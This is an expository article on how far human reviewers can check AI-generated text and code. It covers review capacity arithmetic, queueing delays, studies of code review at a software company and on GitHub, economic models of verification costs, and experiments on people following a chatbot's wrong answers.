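# The limits of human review of AI output and the spread of errors between automated systems

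## What has to be checked, and by whom

Generative AI systems produce text, code and analysis on request, much faster than people can read it. Their output contains errors, so organisations commonly rely on reviewers, people who check the output before anyone uses it. As the volume rises, reviewers run short of time, attention and knowledge. Errors they miss often go straight into another automated system, which builds on them. The limits of human review and the spread of errors between machines are therefore parts of one problem, which is how to keep machine-made work correct when nobody can read all of it.

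The problem is older than generative AI. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that industrial plants installed automatic control because it outperformed the human operator, then asked the operator to monitor it, which she called an impossible task. In *Cognitive Technologies*, Woods (1985) described a "responsibility/authority double-bind" in computer advice, in which the user is responsible for the outcome but can in practice only accept or reject the machine's solution, and so may end up rejecting everything or giving up the decision.

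### Producing and verifying

Verification means finding out whether an output is correct and fit for its use. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (Ma, 2026) describes what this involves for a scientific paper. The verifier has to identify the central claims, find the evidence for each, recover the assumptions (including unstated ones), test whether the evidence supports the claims, judge the methods, and keep track of the limitations. A surface reading is not enough for this. Ma attributes much of the effort to prose itself. An author has something like a graph in mind, with claims tied to evidence and to one another, and flattens it into text that reads well in order. The verifier has to rebuild the graph, and if an AI system wrote the text, there may never have been one. Every person or machine that verifies the paper has to repeat this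 reconstruction, while the author does the work of structuring it only once.

Verification also has no natural end. Karen Feigh, a professor of cognitive engineering at the Georgia Institute of Technology quoted in Wilkins (2026), *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors*, uses the term "verification burden" for the mental effort of trying to regain authority over work that one has partly handed to a system and must still answer for. The writer of a document generally knows when it is done, but a checker has to choose what to check and when to stop without knowing whether the document contains an error, where the error would be or what it would look like. Feigh's account does not establish the much stronger claim in the article's headline, that errors are erasing any productivity gain.

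AI widens the gap between the work of producing a text and the work of checking it, because it removes much of the first without a comparable cut in the second. Ma argues that, until recently, the time, expertise and labour needed to write a plausible paper kept numbers down and gave readers some reason to think the author serious. Tate and Yang (2026), who held a panel discussion with people from industry, report in *‘Like drinking from a firehose’* that a creator with an AI tool can generate a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, even in an unfamiliar field, and that an expert then spends hours reading, correcting and rewriting it. By their estimate, the creator once did about 80% of the work on an advanced draft and the reviewer 20%, but now the creator does less than 20% and the reviewer more than 80%. These figures are impressions, not measured times, and the percentages don't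 show whether the total work rose or fell.

When text is easy to produce, the cues that reviewers use to decide what to check closely also become less reliable. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 2.1 million preprints (papers posted before peer review) and used word patterns in the abstracts to identify those probably written with a large language model. Among preprints since 2023, more complex prose went with a higher chance of publication in a peer-reviewed venue if the paper was apparently written without a model, but a lower chance if it was written with one. Referees' scores for 7,243 submissions to a 2024 machine-learning conference showed the same reversal. The method almost certainly misses authors who edit the model's text heavily, the data end in June 2024, and the study does not establish cause. Still,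 the results suggest that complex prose is no longer a good reason to give a manuscript the benefit of the doubt.

Checking an answer can take less work than producing it, about the same amount, or more. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives examples of each. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but moments to check. The sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to calculate. Fact-checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it. Checking becomes quick if someone first prepares an answer key, or a set of tests that covers a program well.

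Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, find the same pattern in the market. The first AI products to spread widely were chat, images and short pieces of code, all of which a person can judge in seconds. In their economic model, as AI takes on longer tasks, computing power and accumulated knowledge lower the cost of automation, but the cost of verification still depends on human time. A growing body of work therefore becomes cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. A firm then gains by using the output unverified, while others bear part of the risk.

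This argument is theoretical and depends heavily on the assumption that verification will remain tied to people. If machines could verify machines, the gap need not grow. Catalini and colleagues reply that using AI to check AI creates false confidence because of correlated errors, meaning that two systems tend to make mistakes on the same items. How strongly errors correlate is an empirical question, and much of the argument depends on the answer. Ma also replies that anyone who profits from merely plausible output can keep using a worse system, however good the best ones become. This second reply holds regardless of how strongly errors correlate.

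The pull towards skipping the check is visible even in one worker's accounts. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models the expected cost of a task that a worker hands to AI as

cost of using the AI + cost of checking + (chance that the AI is wrong × chance that the check finds the error × cost of doing the task by hand)

because a worker who finds an error redoes the task. Suppose, with invented figures, that a task takes four hours by hand and a quarter of an hour with AI, that one AI draft in ten is wrong, and that an hour's check finds every error. Delegating with the check costs 0.25 + 1 + (0.1 × 1 × 4) = 1.65 hours on average. That is a large saving on four hours, but delegating without the check costs only 0.25. Counted in effort alone, checking always loses. It pays only when someone also counts the harm from missed errors, and that harm may fall on somebody other than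 the worker. In the model, small changes in the worker's or the AI's ability can tip the worker abruptly between doing the task by hand, delegating it with checks and delegating it with none.

### Reading, understanding, verifying, approving and deciding

People use the word "review" for several different acts. Reading is taking in the words. Understanding is being able to explain what a text claims and how its parts depend on each other. Verifying is checking the claims against something outside the text, such as a source document, a recalculation or a test. Approving is allowing the output to go forward, usually under the approver's own name. Deciding is choosing what to do based on the output.

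A purchasing manager reads an AI-drafted comparison of two suppliers to the end and signs a contract with the one it lists as cheaper, without opening the price lists. She has verified nothing, and if the draft swapped the two suppliers' prices, reading it carefully would not reveal the error.

Even a reviewer who reads the output can fail to take it in. Bainbridge described making operators keep a log as a classic way to keep them attentive to a steady process, but remarked that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Similarly, a signature on an AI-drafted report may not show that the signer paid attention to its contents.

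Lockey and Gillespie (2025), in *AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra work*, report from their global research that 66% of employees who use AI at work have relied on its output without evaluating it. This is the share of people who have done so; the share of output that goes unchecked could be far lower. The figure does not explain why they did so, but one possible reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what it did not flag. Another is lack of time. Tate and Yang describe reviewers who "let it go" because they cannot cope with the speed and volume of what reaches them.

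A British case shows that an unverified AI claim can end up in official advice. West Midlands Police advised a local Safety Advisory Group on a football match between Aston Villa and Maccabi Tel Aviv, and the group barred the visiting fans. According to Al-Monitor's *UK police admit mistakes over Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), the police watchdog found eight inaccuracies in the advice, including a reference to a match between the Tel Aviv club and West Ham that an AI system had made up. A list of past fixtures would have exposed the error. The invented match did not necessarily cause the ban. The chief inspector's preliminary review found that the group had based its decision on oral briefings on 7 and 16 October, according to Police Professional's *‘Confirmation bias’ influenced WMP’s recommendation to ban Maccabi Tel Aviv fans*.

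The person who approves AI output is often not the person best able to verify it. Woods observed that when people refer a problem to a human specialist, they generally hand over both authority and responsibility. An AI tool cannot take responsibility, so responsibility stays with people, most often with the organisation that deployed the tool. Someone there needs either the expertise to verify the output or a checker that can do it. (A checker can be a person or a machine; a reviewer is always a person.) Woods left open how much expertise this takes, writing that very little was known about how well people filter another decision maker's solutions. Tate and Yang see this expertise becoming scarcer, because overloaded experts resign and the junior colleagues who may replace them are more willing to trust AI-generated content and approve it quickly.

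### When the next reader is a machine

So far, a person has read the output at the end of the process, however inattentively. A pipeline is a series of automated stages in which each stage's output becomes the next stage's input, so the next reader is a program.

Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, built a typical pipeline for company accounts from four AI agents, programs that each use a language model to do one assigned job. The first agent extracts exact figures from a company's official filings. The second computes yearly changes and ratios, the third writes up the analysis as a narrative of 300 to 500 words, and the fourth edits the narrative and checks it for internal consistency. Only text passes through each hand-off, the point where one stage's output becomes the next stage's input. The editing agent has no access to the filings, so it can spot two sentences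 that contradict each other, but if both rest on the same misread figure, it has nothing to check them against.

The text also comes without provenance, a record of where a claim or file came from and what has happened to it since. A reader of the finished narrative cannot tell which numbers the first agent copied from a filing and which a later agent calculated or supplied.

An organisation can put a gate at any hand-off, meaning a check that can correct, hold or reject an item before the next stage receives it. An alert sent after the item has moved on is not a gate, because the next stage is already working from the error. A gate may be a reviewer or a program, such as one that compares each extracted figure with the filing.

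Limits on human review can let errors spread between automated systems. Suppose a person is meant to verify the figures one system extracts before another analyses them, but the figures arrive faster than that person can check them. The organisation can let the queue grow, check each figure less thoroughly, or let some through unchecked. If it lets some through, the second system analyses them at machine speed without anyone having seen them. Someone may still read the finished report, but by then a wrong figure has gone from a table beside its source to a percentage in a sentence about the company's prospects, and later stages may have added errors of their own.

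### A running example

This example uses an invented office and invented numbers. The office receives 1,000 AI-drafted reports a week, each 5,000 words long. Of these, 40 (4%) contain a serious error, meaning one that could lead the report's user to a wrong decision. Five reviewers have 30 hours each for checking, or 150 hours in all.

What happens to the 40 faulty reports depends on a handful of quantities.

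| Term | Meaning | In the office |
|---|---|---|
| Review capacity | The number of items a group of reviewers can verify in a given time at a stated depth | The number of reports that five people can verify in 150 hours |
| Checked share | The fraction of all items that receive a real check from a person or a machine | The part of the 1,000 reports that gets more than a glance or a signature |
| Detection rate | The fraction of errors in checked items that the checker finds | The part of the serious errors in checked reports that comes to light |
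| Escaped error | An error that passes every check and reaches the point of use | A serious error still in place when someone acts on the report |
| Gain | The average number of errors a stage passes on for each error it receives; above 1 the stage amplifies errors, below 1 it reduces them | If a program turns the reports into summaries, the errors it passes on for each error it takes in |

Review capacity means little unless the depth of review is also stated. A reviewer who only looks for contradictions within each report will check many more reports than one who traces every figure to its source, and the two will find different errors.

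The example assumes a 4% error rate. A real office does not know its error rate until someone checks a sample of reports closely enough to find the errors, and a reviewer who misses half of them will estimate the rate at half its true value.

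## Comparing the volume of AI output with review capacity

Before deciding how to check AI output, an organisation needs to know how much of it people can check. This takes four steps: time one check, calculate the hours needed to check everything, work out the share that reviewers will check, and see whether a queue builds up. The arithmetic is simple, and most of the uncertainty is in the time per check.

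### Step 1: time one check

Reading speed sets a lower limit on review time. In *How many words do we read per minute?*, Brysbaert (2019) combined 190 studies and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. At that speed, a 5,000-word report takes 21 minutes to read. Reading speeds vary, and most people slow down for unfamiliar material, so this figure is only a placeholder until an organisation has timed its own reviewers.

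A second estimate, from Zheng and Meister's *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), is that human behaviour of all kinds runs at about 10 bits a second, where a bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options. For example, a fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about ten bits a second. Zheng and Meister estimate that the senses take in around a billion bits a second.

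This suggests that a bigger screen or a faster feed will not speed up a reviewer much, because the limit is in the person. It does not show how long checking takes, because the amount of information in a text is a poor guide to the time needed to verify it. Tracing a one-line claim about a company's debts may take an afternoon, while comparing a page of standard legal wording with a template may take seconds.

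Checking a report takes longer than reading it because the reviewer has to find the evidence for each claim and judge whether it is good enough. Suppose a report takes 21 minutes to read and contains 40 figures, each of which takes three minutes to trace to its source. A reviewer with an hour can read the report and trace 13 of the figures. Tracing all 40 would take two hours on top of the reading.

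An organisation can get a realistic review time by having several reviewers check a sample of ordinary reports to the depth it wants, and counting all the time they spend, including searching for sources, writing up corrections and rechecking the corrected version. It should use the average, because a few difficult reports can take up much of the time. If nine checks take 40 minutes each and the tenth takes four hours, the average is an hour, although most checks are shorter.

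### Step 2: add up the hours

The office in the running example receives 1,000 reports a week, totaling five million words. At about 240 words a minute, reading them all would take about 347 hours, but the five reviewers have a combined 150 hours a week. If they spent all of that time reading, they would get through 43% of the words and have no time to verify any of them. Dividing the time equally would allow nine minutes per report, and each report takes about 21 minutes to read.

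If each check takes an hour, the reviewers can check 150 reports a week, or 15% of the total. If they pick the reports at random, the 150 will include on average six of the 40 reports with a serious error. The other 34 faulty reports will reach their users however skilled the reviewers are. Checking every report would take 1,000 hours a week and 34 reviewers. Capacity grows only in proportion to the number of reviewers, so a sixth would add 30 reports a week, or three percentage points.

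The volume is likely to grow. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) cites research by Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) which found that large language models tripled the number of new books released on Amazon between 2022 and 2025, while average quality fell. If the office's intake tripled and its staff stayed the same, the reviewers would check 5% of the reports.

### Step 3: calculate the checked share

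The 15% leaves out anything a machine can check. Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, an economics paper about which parts of people's jobs AI can replace, gives a formula that includes both:

checked share = min{1, m + (1 − m) × V / (κ × G)}

| Symbol | Meaning | In the office |
|---|---|---|
| m | The share of checking that a machine can do at any volume | 0.2 |
| V | Human review capacity | 150 hours a week |
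| κ (kappa) | Human time needed per item | 1 hour |
| G | Volume of output | 1,000 reports a week |
| min{1, …} | The smaller of 1 and the result, because nobody can check more than everything | Has no effect here |

The value of m is an assumption, like the other numbers in the example. With this value, the checked share is 0.2 + 0.8 × 150/1,000 = 0.32, or 32%.

The meaning of the 32% depends on what the program checks. Suppose it can fully check 200 reports of a standard kind, and the reviewers pick their 150 at random from all 1,000. The program will already have checked about 30 of those, so the reviewers add 120 and the total is 320. If the reviewers skipped the reports the program had checked, the total would be 350. Suppose instead that the program does a fifth of the checking on every report, for instance by testing whether the sums add up. Then 32% is the share of the checking work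 that gets done, and only 150 reports get a complete check.

The formula also allows a comparison of possible changes.

| Change | Calculation | Checked share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 + 0.8 × 150/1,000 | 32% |
| Volume doubles | 0.2 + 0.8 × 150/2,000 | 26% |
| Number of reviewers doubles | 0.2 + 0.8 × 300/1,000 | 44% |
| Each human check takes half as long | 0.2 + 0.8 × 150/500 | 44% |
| A machine can check 60% | 0.6 + 0.4 × 150/1,000 | 66% |

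As the volume grows, the human part shrinks towards zero and the checked share approaches m, which is 20% in this example. At very high volumes, machines do almost all the checking, so the quality of their checks matters more than the quality of the reviewers. If m is 1, as it might be for work that a complete set of tests covers, extra volume does not reduce the checked share.

An organisation can also use the formula to work out how much output it can accept. If the office wants half its reports checked, it can take in 400 a week, because 0.2 + 0.8 × 150/400 = 0.5. This is one way to act on advice from Christian Catalini, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Murray's *Seeing real value from AI* summarises his advice as scaling automation only as fast as people can trust it.

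Gan points out that the formula describes only capacity. It leaves out the error rate of unchecked output, how reviewers divide their attention between items, and whether anyone acts on the problems found. It also treats the time per check as fixed, although reviewers under pressure can shorten a check by doing less. Halving κ by finding a faster way to trace figures is a real gain, but reviewers could also halve it by tracing half as many figures, which produces the same 44% in the table with a lower detection rate.

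According to Gan's data on ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, reviews have kept pace with submissions since 2021, at about four per paper. But the reviews have become shorter since 2022, and reviewers report less confidence in their judgements. Shorter reviews are not necessarily worse, and the fall in confidence could have various causes, such as less experienced reviewers. Still, an organisation that records only the number of checks would miss both changes.

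### Step 4: check the queue

So far the reviewers have always had a report waiting when they finished the last one, and no report has had to wait for them. If every report in some category must pass a check before anyone uses it, the delay also matters. It depends on utilisation, the fraction of the reviewers' available time that the work takes up. In the simplest standard model, with one reviewer, and with arrivals and checking times that vary at random, the average time from a report's arrival to the end of its check is

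time for one check ÷ (1 − utilisation)

If each check takes one hour on average, a report sent to a reviewer at 80% utilisation takes an average of 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5 hours to be waited on and checked. At 95% utilisation, it takes 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20 hours. The delay is four times as long, although the workload has grown by less than a fifth. A reviewer needs spare time to catch up when several reports arrive together or one check takes longer than usual, and at 95% there is very little.

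Five reviewers who share one queue finish reports sooner, because each report goes to whoever is free first. Under the same assumptions, their average turnaround is about 1.6 hours at 80% load and 4.5 hours at 95%. Turnaround still rises steeply as they approach full load.

When the review work exceeds 100% of the team's capacity, the backlog never clears. If the office required a one-hour check for all 1,000 weekly reports, 850 would be left over each week. After four weeks, 3,400 reports would be waiting, nearly 23 weeks of work for the whole team. In most offices, a report's deadline would arrive before its check, and somebody would send it out unchecked.

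Queues therefore reduce the number of urgent checks an office can realistically promise. If its reviewers could check 150 reports a week at full load, an office that fills 80% of their time can promise 120. Reviewers can work much closer to full load if the checks can wait, or if the office selects a fixed sample every Monday so that arrivals don't vary.

### A software company whose output tripled

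*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses records from a mid-sized business software company to show what people do when the volume of output exceeds their capacity to review it. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set out to double engineers' productivity with AI within a year. The company measured productivity by the number of merged pull requests, which are sets of code changes submitted for review and then added to the main code. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached its target in the tenth month, by which time it attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI.

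| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Volume of pull requests | 1 | 3.1 times as many |
| People acting as reviewers | 1 | 1.5 times as many |
| Pull requests per reviewer | 1 | 2.0 times as many |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a substantive review, meaning one with a comment written by a person | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests that a person approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
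| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The total number of pull requests grew so much that the percentages show only part of the change. If the shares and the volumes refer to roughly the same months, the number of pull requests with a substantive review rose by about two thirds (3.1 × 21/39), only slightly more than the number of reviewers did, while the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold (3.1 × 32/11). Records for individual reviewers are consistent with this. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number approved without comment roughly doubled. Some of those approvals may have followed a careful reading that found no problems, but the records cannot distinguish them from approvals given with little reading.

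The median pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61, so a count of pull requests understates how much the reviewers had to look at.

Delays followed the pattern expected from queue arithmetic until the company changed how it routed pull requests. He and colleagues tracked how long it took for 90% of pull requests to be finished, counting from the first saved change. For those with a substantive human review, this time rose from about 63 hours to a peak of about 114, and it was still around 73 hours in 2026. For all pull requests, it peaked at about 66 hours and then fell because more of them bypassed human reviewers. Late in the period, the company had begun sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval.

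After adjusting for size, AI-labelled pull requests also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than others by the same author in the same month. This is elapsed time, so it may include hours when nobody was working on the change. The difference is still a reason to time checks of AI output separately rather than reuse an earlier average.

Reverts, which undo an earlier change, made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests than before. After merging an AI-labelled change, developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix to the same code repository within two weeks, relative to how often they submitted new features. He and colleagues read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They caution that both measures are coarse and miss many defects, outages and later maintenance problems. They also note that growing volume dilutes the share of reverts, and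 that safer changes may be more likely to carry the AI label. The results could mean that much of the earlier human review was unnecessary, that the AI reviewers caught what people no longer did, or that problems have yet to surface.

The company's results also may not apply elsewhere. It did not cap spending on AI tools and had many new code repositories, where the gains were largest, so He and colleagues treat their productivity estimates as an upper bound, not an industry average. Developers chose when to start using AI, and the estimated average increase in their output after adoption ranged from 14% to 42%, depending on the statistical method. One of the lower estimates was not statistically significant. The figures on review only describe the trend, because there was no comparison company to show what would have happened without AI. They do show that this company merged far more code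 than before while people examined a smaller share of it.

### More code than releases

In a larger study, Demirer and colleagues measured how much of the extra output reaches users. They studied over 100,000 people on GitHub, where developers store and review code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same week of the previous year. The figures below combine the effects of three generations of tools, from those that complete a line of code to agents that carry out a task alone.

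| Output per developer | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of related changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the decline to the human work that remains at each stage. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort. This elasticity measures how easily one can replace the other, and a value well below 1 means that they work mainly in combination. In their model, even an unlimited supply of AI code produces a limited increase in finished software if human effort at the later stages stays the same.

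However, review is only one of those stages. Developers also test a program, polish it and decide whether it is worth releasing. Lines of code are also a weak measure of work, since an AI tool may use ten lines where a person would use three. Eastwood notes in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the most autonomous agents cannot publish a release, so the figure for releases does not include any effect from them. The study is therefore consistent with a human bottleneck, but it does not show how much of that bottleneck is verification.

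Factors other than a shortage of reviewers also limit useful output. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in four app marketplaces since mid-2025, but no increase in how much people used new apps in the apps' first three months. More new apps failed to find even a small audience. Faster review would have brought more such apps to market without necessarily making anyone better off.

### Whether verification becomes the binding constraint

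Catalini and colleagues make the much broader claim that human verification is becoming the binding constraint on economic growth, meaning that an economy needs more of it before it can benefit from more of anything else. Their argument has four premises.

1. *Producing work gets cheaper.* In their model, the cost of automating a task is its difficulty divided by the available computing power and knowledge. Firms automate the task when this cost falls below the wage. With enough computing power, that eventually happens to every task.
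2. *Verifying work stays tied to people.* The cost of verification is the checker's wage multiplied by the time it takes for the truth to come out, divided by the checker's experience. A compiler reports a programming error in milliseconds, while an investment in a new company may take years to turn out well or badly, and somebody is liable in the meantime. Firms pay for verification only up to a certain budget.
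3. *Experience comes from practice.* People gain it by doing routine work or by training in simulations, and it fades if they do neither. If AI takes over the work of junior staff, there will be fewer skilled checkers later.
4. *Firms use output that they cannot afford to verify,* because others bear part of the risk.

In the model, work counts as reliable only if it is both cheap to automate and affordable to verify. The amount of reliable work therefore can't exceed what people can afford to verify, however much computing power there is, and using more AI beyond that limit only adds unverified output.

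Experience further complicates the second premise because it makes a checker both faster and more expensive. If an expert works twice as fast as a beginner but charges three times as much per hour, each check costs 50% more. Catalini and colleagues expect experts to concentrate in fields such as healthcare, finance and defence, where mistakes are serious enough to justify the expense.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but part of it is true by definition. Catalini and colleagues classify any check that can be reduced to a measurement, such as an automated software test, as production rather than verification. When a machine takes over such a check, the check no longer counts as verification, so the remaining verification looks as dependent on people as before. Their model does include tools that lower the cost of verification by revealing errors sooner. How scarce verification will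 be therefore depends heavily on how good these tools become, which the model does not predict.

Machine checking may become cheap as well. In an extension of their model, the cost of a check is the lower of the human cost and a machine cost that falls as computing power grows. They represent their objection about correlated errors as a multiplier, which they set far above 1 but do not estimate. If it were actually close to 1, the gap between production and verification could close for many tasks.

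Some machine checks are also unlikely to share an AI system's mistakes. A program that recalculates a total or compares a figure with an official filing does not rely on a language model's judgement. Catalini and colleagues themselves give protein folding and mathematical proofs as cases where AI is safe to use because checking the answer is easy. At He and colleagues' company, automated review rose from 19% to 84% of pull requests, which shows how quickly coverage can grow. These percentages do not show how many errors the automated reviewers found, which we would need to know to decide how much of that coverage to count towards m.

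Another objection is that much output needs no check. Suppose each report takes an hour to check, at £50 an hour, and one in 25 contains a serious error. Even if reviewers caught every such error, each one found would cost £1,250, and checking would not be worthwhile if the typical error did less damage than that. The model handles such cases badly because its measure of the damage from unverified output counts the volume of that output and how far it departs from what people intended, but not how much harm each piece can do. When harm is slight, a firm will sensibly budget little for verification, but the model then puts the work in the same "Runaway Risk Zone" as dangerous work that nobody has paid to verify.

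This reduces the problem but does not remove it. If 700 of the office's reports were background notes that nobody acted on, and the office knew which ones, full checks of the other 300 would still take twice the hours available. Someone also has to judge which output is harmless, and a firm that does not pay for the harm its output causes has little reason to judge carefully. Catalini and colleagues argue for liability rules partly because a firm that had to pay for its errors would spend more on finding them.

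The weakest part of the argument is its lack of measurement. Catalini and colleagues take wages, verification budgets and the growth of computing power as given, and do not estimate how long errors stay hidden in different kinds of work or how quickly expertise fades. Given its assumptions, the model can therefore show the direction of a change but not its speed or size. Murray mentions one figure that Catalini and colleagues use to show the gap widening, a rise in AI accuracy from 4.4% to 71.7% within a year on SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks. This figure measures what AI can produce but not the cost of verifying it.

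The evidence on the third premise is mixed. Murray also mentions research, cited by Catalini and colleagues, in which employment among younger workers in jobs exposed to AI fell by about 16%. Gan found no shift away from workers of entry age in United States survey data, although the data did not record hiring. Any shortage of experienced checkers would appear only when the juniors missing from today's workforce would have become senior, and Gan describes that prediction as untested.

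He and colleagues provide the closest thing to a direct test, and it supports a narrower claim. A shortage of reviewers limits how much work people verify, but it limits how much work an organisation uses only if someone there refuses to release unverified work. Over the period they studied, the median reviewer wrote no more reviews with comments than before, which is consistent with a fixed human capacity. The company's output kept growing, however. It merged 91% of its pull requests at the start and 85% at the end, while the total number of pull requests tripled.

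## Checking one piece of AI output

An organisation can check every item it receives and still miss most errors if each check finds few of them. The share of errors found depends on how reviewers carry out each check and on whether their tools help or hinder them.

### The steps of a check

In this invented example, an AI-drafted report recommends that a company move to a warehouse in Leeds. The recommendation is based on one sentence: the Leeds site costs £410,000 a year (12% less than the present one), holds 9,000 pallets and is available from March.

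The reviewer first splits the text into claims. The sentence being checked makes four, about the rent, the comparison, the capacity and the date. It also implies that the two rents cover the same things. A reviewer who judges the sentence as a whole may recognise one part as true and accept the rest without checking it. A tick beside each paragraph, with nothing to show which claim it refers to, is a sign of this.

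The next step is to find the claims that the decision depends on. A useful test is how wrong each figure would have to be to change the decision. If £410,000 is 12% less than the present rent, the present rent is about £466,000, so the Leeds rent could be almost 14% higher than stated before the saving disappeared. The company needs room for 8,500 pallets, and a capacity just 6% lower than stated would rule the site out, so capacity is the first thing to check. Reviewers go wrong by checking easy things such as dates, spelling and totals, and end up with a long list of corrections that could not have changed the recommendation.

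The reviewer then checks each of these claims against an independent source, meaning one that would still be right if the report were wrong. The landlord's measured plan qualifies, but a second summary from the same AI system does not, nor does a web page from which the system may have taken the figure. If the report cites a document, the reviewer has to find the relevant passage and compare it with the claim, because the document may be real and still not support the claim. A reviewer who can't name the page where the figure appears probably hasn't made this comparison.

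A reviewer has to search for omissions separately, because nothing in the text draws attention to them. This requires a list of what the report should cover, which the reviewer should preferably write before reading it. For a warehouse, the list might include service charges, the length of the lease, access for lorries and the cost of fitting out the building. If the Leeds building has no racking and installing it costs £300,000, that is more than five years' savings on the rent. A report that leaves this out may still be true in every sentence. A reviewer whose corrections never add anything to the text is probably not looking for omissions.

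The reviewer also records what nobody has checked.

| Claim | Checked against | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Holds 9,000 pallets | Landlord's measured plan | Correct once the racking is in |
| Costs £410,000 a year | Draft lease | Correct, without service charge |
| Costs 12% less than the present site | Current lease | Correct |
| Cost of racking | Supplier's quotation | Missing from the report: £300,000 |
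| Free from March | Not checked | |
| The other 37 figures | Not checked | |

Without a record of which figures the reviewer checked, the next reader may assume a signature covers the whole report, and a program that receives the file cannot distinguish the three verified figures from the other 37.

Finally, the reviewer decides whether to approve the report, correct it, hold it or send it back. An error in one of the few claims checked is a reason to doubt the unchecked claims, so correcting only the errors found may not be enough. In this case, the reviewer should send the report back because the missing cost affects the recommendation. A reviewer who corrects many reports but never sends one back may be treating approval as the default.

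### How often people overrule a wrong answer

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, measured how often people follow a chatbot's wrong answers, which is one side of automation bias. They call adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender." They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over part of a task but keeps reasoning about the whole. Nave's example of offloading, quoted in Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), is using a calculator.

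Their three experiments had 1,372 participants and 9,593 trials. Each participant answered seven puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants with access to a chatbot could consult it as much as they liked before typing their own answer. Shaw and Nave had secretly set the chatbot to give the right answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer on others, each with a short rationale.

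In the first experiment, people without a chatbot answered 45.8% of the puzzles correctly. People with one answered 71.0% correctly when the chatbot was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. Both figures include the nearly half of trials on which participants didn't consult it.

Across all the experiments, when participants consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed it 73.2% of the time. They overruled it and answered correctly 19.7% of the time, and overruled it but still answered incorrectly 7.1%.

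The 73.2% figure overstates how often the chatbot misled people. More than half of the unaided answers were also wrong, and the chatbot's wrong answer was the intuitive one, so some participants would have given it anyway. Those who consulted the chatbot may also have been the least sure of their own answers. The fall from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm, because Shaw and Nave assigned people to the two groups at random.

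Access to the chatbot also made people more confident, although about half its answers were wrong. In the first experiment, average confidence was 77.0% with the chatbot and 65.3% without it. Confidence did not fall significantly as participants saw more wrong answers. In the third experiment, participants rated each answer separately and were about as confident when the chatbot was wrong as when it was right. A reviewer's confidence is therefore weak evidence that an output is correct.

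Participants overruled the chatbot's wrong answers less often under time pressure and more often when they had incentives and feedback. With a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle, the share of wrong answers that they correctly overruled fell by about 12 percentage points, to 6.2%. In the third experiment, one group received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. This group overruled 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also followed its right answers slightly more often, which suggests that they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious.

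Even so, the group with pay and feedback followed most of the wrong answers. They got 64.2% of puzzles right without the chatbot, but only 45.5% when it was set to be wrong. The experiment also does not separate the effect of pay from the effect of feedback. A reviewer at work seldom learns straight away whether an approval was correct. Feedback quickly reveals the danger of trusting a system that is wrong half the time, but someone who followed every answer from a system that was wrong only 4% of the time would be told they were correct 96 times in 100.

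People were more likely to follow AI's wrong answers if they trusted AI more, and less likely if they scored higher on a short reasoning test. These are correlations, but they suggest an organisation should be careful about choosing its keenest AI users as reviewers.

It is unclear how far these results apply to professional review. The puzzles were designed to mislead intuition, participants could choose whether to consult the chatbot, and nobody was given the job of checking its answers. An accountant can check a total against a ledger, but the participants had no comparable way to detect a wrong answer. However, an accountant who sees few errors has less reason to look for them.

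### What people say about their own checking

Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025 and asked in an open question whether they checked generative AI results, and if so, why and how. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer, 669 (75%) said they checked at least sometimes, including 13% who said they always did. Another 24% said they rarely or never checked.

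This is compatible with the experiments, because someone who checks occasionally can still accept most wrong answers. Kelley and colleagues' 75% is also a share of people, while Shaw and Nave's 73.2% is a share of wrong answers. The same person could truthfully belong to both that 75% and the 66% of employees in the survey mentioned earlier who had relied on AI output without evaluating it.

The answers about method are more informative. A quarter of those who gave a usable answer mentioned comparing the output with other sources, such as a search engine or the pages the AI system had cited. A few compared several AI tools, which helps only if the tools do not make the same mistakes. Eleven percent said they checked when something looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew. Kelley and colleagues point out that this method fails for errors that look right. The wrong answers in Shaw and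 Nave's puzzles were errors of this type.

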